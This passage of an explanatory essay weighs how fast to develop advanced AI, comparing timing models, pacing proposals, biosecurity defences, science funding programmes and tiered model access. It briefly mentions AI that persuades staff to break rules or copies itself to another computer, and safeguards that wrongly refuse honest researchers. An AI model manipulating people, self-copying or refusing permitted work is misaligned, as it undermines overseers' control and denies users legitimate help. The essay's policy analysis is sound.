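The basic model also overstates the harm of short delays because it gives everyone a constant 1-in-40 chance of dying each year. This produces the right average of 40 remaining years, but it would mean 200 million deaths a year, more than three times the real number. Most people die when they are old, so fewer people would die during a short delay than the model implies. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day amounts to about 0.8% of the world's population each year. With that rate, if the risk is 20% and falls by 10% a year, the best delay in the same model is about 11 years instead of eight months.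 The correct delay is somewhat shorter, because people now alive would grow older as they waited, but it is still years long.

A more detailed version of the model supports an approach Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", in which companies would develop the technology quickly, then pause for a few months or years before using it widely. Researchers would learn most about safety once they had the system to study. In one scenario, the risk starts at 20%, and safety work cuts it at a rate of 70% a year for about four months and then 25% a year for another year. The best pause in that scenario is 1.3 years.

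This plan requires the people in charge to stop when the system is most valuable to them. Bostrom recognises part of this problem, saying that safety tests are useful only if decision-makers are willing and able to act on the results. The paper also lists ways a pause could backfire. Work might move to less careful companies or countries, or to the military. Chips and better methods might accumulate during the pause and cause a dangerous burst of progress when it ends. A short pause might also become a permanent ban.

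People differ in how long they should want to wait. Those who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and less time, so Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst-off favours launching sooner. Binder's earlier paper, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), finds that humanity could rationally accept a risk of a few percent, and that people who care only about their own survival should accept a higher risk.

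Critics object to the paper's emphasis as well as its conclusions. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls the case for speeding up AI abhorrent in present circumstances. In an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader complains that the conclusion depends on unusual assumptions that the paper should have put first, and another points out that the subtitle mentions "existing people". The subtitle is clear enough, but readers can easily remember the comparison with surgery and forget that limit. The comparison leaves out future generations, who would also be lost if AI caused human extinction.

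### When getting there sooner gains nothing

The case for faster progress usually assumes that life keeps improving, so bringing everything forward by a year makes every later year better. In Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), philosopher Toby Ord points out that this argument leaves out humanity's eventual end. The value of faster progress depends on whether it also brings that end forward.

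Suppose that humanity has four years left, with a quality of life of 10, 11, 12 and 13, for a total of 46. Advancing all progress by a year means skipping the first year:

- If an asteroid ends the story on a fixed date, people get years worth 11, 12, 13 and 14. The total rises to 50.
- If the cause is a technology that people will invent after the year worth 13, they get years worth 11, 12 and 13, then nothing. The total falls to 36.

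In the second case, people reach the good years sooner but have one fewer year overall. Giving future years less weight can make this look like a gain, but Ord objects that doing so only favours people today at the expense of people who live later.

Ord argues that the historical record, however good, can't settle whether faster progress is good, because it doesn't show whether progress is also bringing humanity's end closer. With AI that is a serious possibility, since the catastrophe people fear most would come from the technology itself. But the argument applies to advancing everything equally. If AI brought forward a vaccine or a way to detect new viruses more than it brought forward the threat, it could lengthen humanity's future.

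### Whether speed shortens the dangerous period

Trammell and Aschenbrenner are more optimistic. In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), they argue that faster technological progress usually lowers the chance that humanity ever destroys itself, even if it raises the danger for a while.

The argument depends on a distinction between two kinds of risk. State risk comes from living with a technology, such as nuclear weapons, and builds up over time. Transition risk comes from developing something new and builds up with each new development.

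Suppose the world has to pass through a dangerous stage lasting 50 years, with a 0.5% chance of catastrophe each year. The total risk is about 22%. If technology advances twice as fast, the stage lasts 25 years and the total risk falls to about 12%. But if the extra speed also doubles the yearly risk, the total is about 22% again, and if it triples the yearly risk, about 31%.

Stopping progress isn't safe either, because if the yearly risk never falls, a catastrophe will happen eventually. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to 1924. The yearly risk might be lower at first, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the past century again.

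Trammell and Aschenbrenner also explain why the danger might pass. As people get richer, extra spending matters less to them and survival matters more, so they are willing to give up more for safety. Risk could therefore rise and then fall as technology advances, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. In a revised version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may easily be high.

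According to *Summary: High risk, low reward*, philosopher David Thorstad objects that an earlier draft of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's paper made consumption the source of the danger, when technology is the more likely source. The 2024 version partly answers this by letting technology raise the risk directly. Its result still depends on someone choosing good safety policies, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that sufficiently extreme policy failures could reverse it.

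A bigger problem with applying the argument to AI is that it assumes safeguards and technology speed up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safeguards improve at the same pace however fast technology grows. Humanity then has a chance of surviving for ever if technology grows slowly enough, but no chance if it grows faster than a certain rate. AI could easily cause this imbalance, because it can multiply research much more easily than it can multiply competent regulators.

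AI safety research might also fall behind AI research in general. In an online discussion of the 2020 draft *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, one reader raises Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that the work of building unsafe AI is easier to divide up than the work of building safe AI. If so, a million artificial researchers would speed up the unsafe work more. In the growth formula, the crowding parameter λ would be higher for making AI powerful than for making it safe, though nobody has measured either value.

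### Clancy's estimate for science as a whole

Clancy estimates the benefits of ordinary science and the harm from one particular danger. Counting its effects on incomes and health, an average dollar spent on science does about 70 times as much good as a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year. The danger is a "time of perils", which begins when science makes it much easier to engineer deadly viruses. Faster science brings forward both the benefits and the start of this period.

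If there is no chance of civilisation ending, the benefits of faster progress outweigh the new dangers unless those dangers kill more than about 0.15% of people each year. That would be 12 million deaths a year at today's population, and the forecasts Clancy uses are much lower.

The forecasts come from a tournament in which 170 people spent dozens of hours debating the risks. Half were superforecasters, people with a good record of predicting events in the near future, and half were experts on the subject. They estimated the chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity within a five-year period:

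| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.25% | 1.5% | 4% |
| Experts | 1.22% | 8% | 10.25% |

The groups disagree far more about the end of civilisation. Clancy calculates that the experts' forecasts imply a yearly extinction risk 140 times as high as the superforecasters'. With the experts' figure, in one version of the model, the risk outweighs the benefits of faster science if humanity's future is worth more than 100 years of life at today's level. If that limit changes in inverse proportion to the risk, the superforecasters' figure would raise it to about 14,000 years. Someone who cares about the next few generations could then favour faster science, while someone who hopes for a very long future might not.

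Clancy leans towards the superforecasters. They have a better record on short-term questions, but no group has a track record of predicting extinction. The forecasts also date from 2022, before people had seen what current AI can do in a laboratory or on a computer.

The model leaves out the risk of losing control of AI and bases its estimate of the benefits on the past record of science, so it can't show whether AI-driven science is worth the danger. It does suggest that accidents and limited attacks are unlikely to outweigh the benefits of science, so the decision depends mainly on the small chance of a catastrophe from which the world could never recover.

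### The dispute over delaying medicines

These questions became a public argument in September 2026, when Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on companies to slow the rate at which they improve AI. Amodei still thought that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years, and mentioned that his own father had died of a disease that became curable a few years later. But he had concluded that work on preventing the risks needed time to keep up. OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk responded favourably, according to Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*

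Supporters of fast AI development argued that slowing work on the most advanced systems would delay life-saving medicines. Primack and Rychlewski answered that this was rhetoric, since AI had shown few results in drug trials.

That answer is only partly convincing, because the record comes mainly from older systems, while a slowdown would affect future ones. If Amodei is right about the next ten years, slowing down will lead to deaths that faster progress would have prevented.

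But slowing the improvement of AI would do less harm than the figure of 55 million deaths implies. People could still use existing models, and trials already under way would continue. The slowdown would delay only the medicines that a better model would help to find and today's models wouldn't. Given how long trials take, even Bostrom doubts that AI just short of human level would quickly lower death rates.

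### Proposals for setting the pace

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, describes four options from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group:

- Companies temporarily stop improving their most capable models and use all their computing power to serve customers.
- Companies reserve minimum shares of computing power for customers and published safety research, such as 70% and 25%.
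- Companies do AI research only with older models, for example ones from nine months earlier.
- Outside assessors limit each company's risk of causing an existential catastrophe, for example to 1% a month.

The last limit is looser than it sounds, because at 1% a month a single company would have about an 11% chance of causing a catastrophe within a year. In the simplest calculation, a reduction in risk one-sixteenth as large would justify a year's delay.

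Amodei (2026) returned to the subject in November with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He argues that the risk of disaster depends on how companies build AI and how governments oversee it, rather than being fixed like the odds of a dice roll. The essay proposes principles for legislation and lists steps that Anthropic is taking voluntarily. It opposes stopping or pausing AI development, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

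In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) welcomes the essay but says it doesn't go far enough. He thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, far longer than the United States' lead over China, and so will probably require an international agreement. He proposes pausing AI research as soon as possible and then negotiating. If China's government refuses any deal, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing their lead.

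Both sides are making assumptions about how much safety researchers can achieve in a year. Gan's model shows how much depends on this. It covers the period from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that beats top experts at virtually everything, which would take 18 months at full speed. Using the AI Futures Project's judgements, it starts with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A company could lower that chance as follows:

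1. For a year, it uses all its computing power for safety research.
2. By then its computing power has quadrupled, so it can repeat the development it would have done originally with an eighth of its computing power instead of half.
3. It uses the rest for more safety research, and finishes 12 months later than it would have done at full speed.

If safety research is at least 69% as productive as the main estimate assumes, this plan's one-year delay cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 8% or less, a reduction of at least 67 percentage points. Many people will find 75% far too high. If the chance started at 7.5% and the delay had the same effect on the underlying danger, the chance would fall by about seven points, still ten times the reduction needed to break even. At a starting chance of 0.75%, the delay would only just break even.

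But slowing down can also raise the risk. If safety research achieves nothing, reserving computing power for customers and safety raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points in the model, because the world spends longer with dangerous systems. Doing AI research with older models raises it by 16.8 points. Even if safety research achieves nothing, a 12-month pause at the start slightly lowers the risk, because the early models are less dangerous and the company can later move through the dangerous stage faster. A pause after about month 13 raises the risk, so Bostrom's plan to pause late works only if researchers learn a lot from the finished system.

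The plan in Gan's model would also hurt scientists who use AI, because customers would receive no service until the end of the 30 months. If safety research is as productive as the main estimate, the company could disrupt service less by doing only safety research for 7.5 months and then dividing its computing power among all three uses. Customers would then lose about 4% of the value of the service over five years, and the chance of catastrophe would again be 8%.

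All these numbers are judgements, as Gan says, and nobody has measured how much a year of research improves safety. The people best placed to measure it mostly work for companies that profit from going faster. Karpf notes that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its head asked for a slower pace, and questions whether the industry should regulate itself. Outside assessors with access to the companies' models would help with both the lack of measurements and the conflict of interest.

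### Do the benefits need general AI?

Instead of building human-level AI, whether soon or later, companies could build narrower systems for science, which might deliver many of the benefits without the greatest danger. AlphaFold, for example, can't write its own code, persuade an employee to break the rules or copy itself to another computer.

Narrow systems such as AlphaFold and AI weather models have already proved useful. For much of climate change and poverty, the main job is to build and deliver things that already exist, so waiting for human-level AI does less harm there than one might assume from the number of deaths.

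Several readers of Planned Obsolescence argue for this middle way, with caution about the most general models and continued progress on medical ones. Others reply that the greatest benefits need general AI. The evidence from mathematics and physics favours the second group, because the best results there came from general models that can write programs, read papers and reason about almost anything. Narrow systems also need large, tidy datasets, which rarely exist for neglected diseases, and people still have to choose the questions and connect the results of different systems. In Benjamin Jones's model, a tenfold speed-up requires AI to take over half of researchers' tasks. A collection of narrow systems might do that, but a general system would do it more easily.

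Narrow AI isn't always safe, either. One reader warns that a system as good at viral genomes as GPT-4 is at language could threaten civilisation. Someone with bad intentions could use such a system to cause harm even if it had no goals of its own. Specialised AI for science therefore reduces the risk of losing control much more than the risk of misuse. It is most attractive for work such as improving batteries or predicting floods, where neither risk is large.

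If narrow systems could provide half of the life-saving benefits during a delay, the delay would lead to at most about 27 million deaths a year instead of 55 million. The break-even point would fall from 0.7 to about 0.34 percentage points. The figure of half is only an illustration, and it may be too optimistic for drugs, given how little AlphaFold has changed early drug research so far.

Bostrom's own model gives another reason to build medical AI first. If people became confident that deaths from ageing would fall by 90% within five years, even without superintelligence, they could wait 50 years for safer superintelligence with less risk of dying than they now face in waiting ten. Bostrom considers such a breakthrough more plausible if superintelligence is still decades away.

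## Choosing which research to speed up first

Building medical AI before superintelligence would change both how fast technologies arrive and in what order. The order matters because some technologies protect people from the dangers of others. A vaccine factory that is ready when somebody releases an engineered virus can save far more people than one that opens two years later.

Bostrom called this idea differential technological development in a 2002 paper on threats to human survival. He thought it was probably impossible to prevent a technology that is feasible and very profitable, but that people could influence how fast each technology develops and which comes first. He argued that they should slow dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against other technologies. In biology, that meant promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors, and delaying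 biological weapons for as long as possible.

Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, developed this into a principle for governments, charities and companies that fund or regulate research. It covers three kinds of protective technology:

- Safety technologies make a risky technology less harmful, such as software that helps DNA suppliers spot dangerous orders.
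- Defensive technologies limit the damage, as vaccines do.
- Substitutes provide the same benefit with less risk, as solar power does when it replaces coal.

*Differential technology development* cites clean energy as its precedent. Governments have deliberately advanced clean energy ahead of other technologies because it reduces the harm from fossil fuels.

### Vaccines, detection and engineered viruses

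Suppose that in ten years, people with modest skills will be able to engineer a virus that could cause a catastrophe, but that it will take 15 years to develop defences that can detect a new virus within days and supply a vaccine within weeks. Suppose also that the chance of a catastrophe is 1% a year during the five years in between, and zero once the defences are ready. The table shows how AI could change this.

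| | Danger arrives (year) | Defences ready (year) | Years exposed | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 10 | 15 | 5 | 4.9% |
| AI doubles the speed of both | 5 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 2.5% |
| AI doubles the speed of dangerous research but speeds up defences by only a quarter | 5 | 12 | 7 | 6.8% |
| The same, but restrictions delay the danger by three years | 8 | 12 | 4 | 3.9% |
| AI doubles the speed of defences only | 10 | 7.5 | 0 | 0% |

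Speeding up everything equally makes the world safer here, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner would expect. The third row is the worrying case, and it could easily happen unintentionally, because trials and regulators slow down only the defences. But attackers have to do laboratory work, which AI can't yet do for them, so the imbalance may be smaller than assumed in the table.

A defence is ready only when it is in place. For example, a cheap test for new viruses in sewage protects nobody until cities install it and someone has the authority to act on the results.

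### Objections to steering research

Some research that protects people could also help someone harm them. To design a vaccine that lasts, researchers want to know how a virus might change to escape it, and that knowledge could also help someone make such a virus. Tomašev and colleagues mention AI models that have designed viruses to kill bacteria. These viruses could help treat infections that antibiotics no longer cure, but a more general ability to design viruses would be much more dangerous.

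Disease research varies a lot in how much it could help someone cause harm, and a funder can start with the work that would help least. Work on air filters, sewage monitoring and spare vaccine factories teaches people almost nothing about making a virus worse. Supporters of experiments that make a pathogen more dangerous in order to study it should have to show that no safer experiment would answer the question.

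Another objection is that nobody can predict what a technology will lead to. Something that looks dangerous by itself may turn out to be necessary for a later defence. Sandbrink and colleagues reply that people can sometimes anticipate a technology's effects and can sometimes change its timing. Clean energy is an unusually easy case, because everyone knew which gases did the harm and that solar panels don't emit them. In biology, the effects of a new method may be unclear for years. Still, a funder who spreads money evenly is also predicting something, that all the projects are about equally safe, which is harder to believe than some of the obvious distinctions between them.

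Rivals may also refuse to delay dangerous research. *The Genesis Mission*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that China will not slow its scientific efforts and already leads the United States in some areas. This is a serious problem for any such delay, which works only if most of the capable countries and companies take part. It is a much weaker objection to speeding up defences, because a country with good detection and fast vaccines is safer whatever its rivals do. Those defences may even discourage an attack by making it less likely to succeed. The case for speeding up defences is therefore stronger than the case for delaying dangerous research, although the table suggests that even a few years' delay can be valuable.

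### A procedure for funders, laboratories and governments

1. Name the outcome as a change in people's lives or in the world, such as halving deaths from a particular disease by 2036. "More research on the disease" is not an outcome.
2. List the steps between an idea and that outcome, and estimate how much the outcome would improve if each step had twice the capacity. The step with the largest improvement is the tightest bottleneck. For the research steps, the method for estimating a field's ceiling gives a first answer.
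3. Pay for whatever that step lacks, which may be trials, laboratories, data or delivery. Add AI researchers once there is capacity to test and use what they produce.
4. Ask what harm the results or tools could do, and limit access to the dangerous ones before the work begins.
5. Measure the outcome, and move the money when the bottleneck moves.

Imagine a charity that wants treatments for a neglected disease. Scientists propose 40 candidates a year, local hospitals can test two, and one in ten of those tested works. That gives one new treatment every five years. If AI raises the number of candidates to 400 a year, the wait is still five years, because the hospitals can still test only two. Paying for two more trials a year would cut the wait to two and a half years.

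AI could achieve the same if one in five of the candidates it chose worked, and the two improvements together would cut the wait to 15 months. So the third step still allows AI to be used early. Tomašev and colleagues expect better ranking of ideas before expensive tests to be highly valuable.

AI can also help to find the bottleneck. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* describes an aid team in Burkina Faso that used Claude to turn clinic registers into digital dashboards. The dashboards showed that more than 6,000 women had come for prenatal care but only 1,762 had given birth with a health worker present. The team is still investigating the gap, and some births may be missing from the records. If the gap is real, a new drug would do little to close it, because the women need transport, staff or a reason to trust the clinic.

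The same report has an example of why the fifth step matters. The World Health Organization's Africa office now produces its report on an Ebola outbreak in under an hour, instead of up to a day. Faster reports are a useful output, but they improve the outcome, which is how many people catch Ebola, only if somebody acts on them sooner.

A laboratory can follow most of this procedure with its own budget. Governments can do more, because they can also change the rules for trials or permits when those are the bottleneck.

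### Why AI researchers may go elsewhere

Companies will mostly use AI to research products that customers can pay for. Klinova, who heads work on AI for development at the UN Secretary-General's innovation lab, points out that an AI able to discover drugs would not necessarily be used to find treatments for diseases common in poor countries. Drug companies could already have done more of that work, and the reasons they didn't would still apply.

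Cheaper research removes only some of those reasons. Suppose a vaccine for a tropical disease would cost $300 million to discover and $500 million to test and bring to market, counting failures. If poor countries could pay $200 million more than the vaccine cost to make, a company would lose $600 million. AI that cut the cost of discovery by 90% would reduce the loss to $330 million, but a company would still have no commercial reason to develop the vaccine.

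Klinova adds that if AI's abilities stay uneven, researchers may never develop the ones that poor countries need most. AI researchers like to extend methods that already work, and there is no agreed list of the abilities that would help most. She proposes an international platform to identify shared needs and direct money, computing and data towards them. She has an interest in the idea because her organisation is building a prototype, but the gap she describes is real.

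One tool for changing the incentives is a purchase commitment, in which donors promise in advance to buy a product that meets a set standard. In the example, donors could cover the $330 million loss by promising an extra $3.30 per dose for 100 million doses, and they would pay nothing if the vaccine failed. Without AI, they would have to promise an extra $6 per dose, so cheaper discovery makes purchase commitments more affordable. In 2007, five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion in this way for vaccines against pneumococcal disease, a major cause of pneumonia. Those vaccines were already close to market, so the pledge is stronger evidence that commitments lead companies to build factories than that they lead companies to start new research.

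Prizes suit problems with a precise test of success, but money may not be the main attraction. OpenAI spent several million dollars on computing for a problem with a $1 million prize, presumably because solving it would bring fame. A prize for progress on a neglected disease would need to bring some of that fame too, perhaps through a public contest between AI companies.

Public computing grants give scientists AI they couldn't otherwise afford. They do little for a project that is waiting for a trial.

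Open data helps everyone working on a problem, so no single company wants to pay for it. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) announced more than $125 million in grants from the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that governs OpenAI, to create and preserve datasets for medical research. One project will test whether AI can predict how drugs are absorbed and spread through the body. The foundation expects many remaining medical breakthroughs to need new observations as well as better models. An organisation so close to an AI company has good reason to say that models are enough, so its decision to pay for data is fairly good evidence that data are a bottleneck.

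### The Genesis Mission

The largest attempt to direct AI towards science is the US government's Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025. The Department of Energy leads the mission, which aims to double scientific productivity within a decade (Zhang, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, 2026). The table draws on the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026), AIP's *The Week of July 27, 2026* (2026), NIH's *Statement on the Launch of the Bio Genesis Mission* (2026) and IANS's *Trump unveils $6 billion US science push* (2026). Some of the sums may overlap, so they can't simply be added up.

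| Who pays | Amount | What for |
|---|---|---|
| More than 15 federal agencies | Over $5 billion | Research awards, data and facilities |
| Department of Defense | Over $1.5 billion in 2026 and 2027 | Its part of the mission |
| National Institutes of Health (NIH) | Over $1.2 billion in 2026 and 2027 | Medical research that fits the mission's goals |
| Eleven companies | $2.4 billion | Computing and AI tools |
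| NIH, Department of Energy and Biohub, a research organisation | $1.8 billion | Virtual models of cells |
| National Science Foundation and Department of Energy | Over $100 million | Instruments and autonomous laboratories |

Nvidia pledged $1 billion of the companies' total, AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million. *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that the pledges consist of AI tools and computing credits. Together they are worth 24 times as much as the new money for instruments and autonomous laboratories. The comparison is a little unfair because the government already runs many laboratories, but it suggests that analysis will get cheaper much faster than experiments will.

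The 18 research challenges on the White House's list include chronic disease, childhood cancer, the electricity grid and early detection of biological threats. The list names neither climate change nor poverty, though some of the work would help with climate change. The Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026) reports that the largest of the first 278 awards is $60 million over three years, for building and running nuclear facilities faster and more cheaply. The department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) adds 12 awards, worth $159 million, which include work on fusion and geothermal energy. The work would not help with poor countries' problems in the same indirect way, except perhaps through better crops.

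Three of the challenges concern nuclear weapons: designing and certifying components faster, qualifying new materials, and tracing nuclear material to its source. Tracing is mainly protective, but faster weapons design could either deter attacks or provoke rivals into speeding up their own, and AI can't settle which.

The mission's main goal, which the White House describes as doubling America's research and development output, is also a poor one by the fifth step of the procedure. If officials measured output by counting papers, AI could probably double it within a few years without curing anyone. NIH has a better target of halving, within ten years, the time a discovery takes to reach the people who need it. This will be hard because trials and approval take eight years of the 13-year path to a new drug in the earlier example, so even instant discovery would miss the target of six and a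 half years. NIH will have to change trials as well as research. To show success by 2036, it needs drugs that start on the faster path by about 2030.

It isn't clear how much of the money is new. Kovac (*U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*, 2026) reports that the $5 billion comes from existing agencies such as NASA and the National Science Foundation, while total federal research funding is due to fall in 2027. Darío Gil, who runs the mission, disputes reports that his office is diverting research funds to it, according to Zhang. He also says Congress must give science more money for the effort to last (Axios, *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push*, 2026). Agencies will worsen the bottleneck if they pay for AI by cutting the experiments that would test its ideas.

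Kovac also describes a dispute over who should choose the research. Thousands of scientists object to a proposed rule that would let political appointees, instead of scientists who review each other's proposals, decide which projects get federal grants. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, says that too few grants now go to groundbreaking ideas. Reviewers do often favour safe projects, but appointees have even less reason to fund a problem whose solution will come long after they leave office.

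### Company and foundation programmes

Anthropic offers researchers free use of Claude and has partnered with 20 foundations, institutions and research groups, according to its *AI for Science expands to foundations and research institutions* (2026). It has also started its own drug discovery programme and given grants for rare diseases (ASCO AI in Oncology's *Anthropic Enters the Health-Care Arena*, 2026), and it plans to study overlooked diseases (WTOP News' *AI giant Anthropic creates drug research tool, plans its own studies*, 2026).

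Rare diseases also affect people in rich countries, where companies can charge very high prices for drugs to treat them. Experts told CBS News in *Anthropic is betting AI can help conquer disease* that Anthropic's work on drugs could be lucrative. That is no reason to object to the work, but grants and donated computing will do more for malaria than a programme that has to earn a profit.

In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation also gave $40 million to a cancer centre in North Carolina for data that could make personalised cancer vaccines more effective, as ABC7's *OpenAI foundation gifts UNC Lineberger a $40M grant for research* (2026) reports. Such data might show whether AI chooses good targets, which the melanoma trial couldn't.

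### One model with two levels of access

Companies can also steer research by deciding who may use a model and for what. On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which are its most capable models for difficult technical work, according to its *Announcements* page. Both are the same underlying model. Fable is available to everyone and has strong safeguards on biology and cybersecurity, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use Mythos.

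Two levels of access are useful because safeguards are imperfect. If a million people ask a model about viruses and ten of them mean harm, a safeguard that wrongly refuses 1% of honest users turns away about 10,000 people. A company with only one version has to either obstruct those people or risk helping the ten. A second version lets honest researchers apply for the help they need.

Vetting may put small laboratories at a disadvantage. A laboratory in Kinshasa that studies Ebola may find it much harder than a large American university to prove that it does medical research, although its work may be more urgent. Restricted access could therefore worsen the neglect that other programmes are trying to reduce, unless companies help such laboratories to apply. Restricting access also delays the danger only until someone releases an equally capable model without restrictions, so defenders have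 to prepare before then.

### Signs that the direction is wrong

- AI companies keep announcing solutions to famous problems, while the share of their computing that goes to neglected diseases or crops stays tiny or secret.
- The list of untested drugs and materials grows every year, but the number of trials and laboratory tests doesn't.
- New treatments reach rich patients sooner, but poor countries wait as long as ever. A funder could check whether the next malaria vaccine gets into routine use faster than RTS,S did.
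- Programmes report projects, papers and computing credits years after they should have results. The Genesis Mission's 297 projects are a reasonable thing to count in its first year, but not in its fifth.
- Models get better at designing viruses, while the time from detecting a new virus to vaccinating people stays the same.
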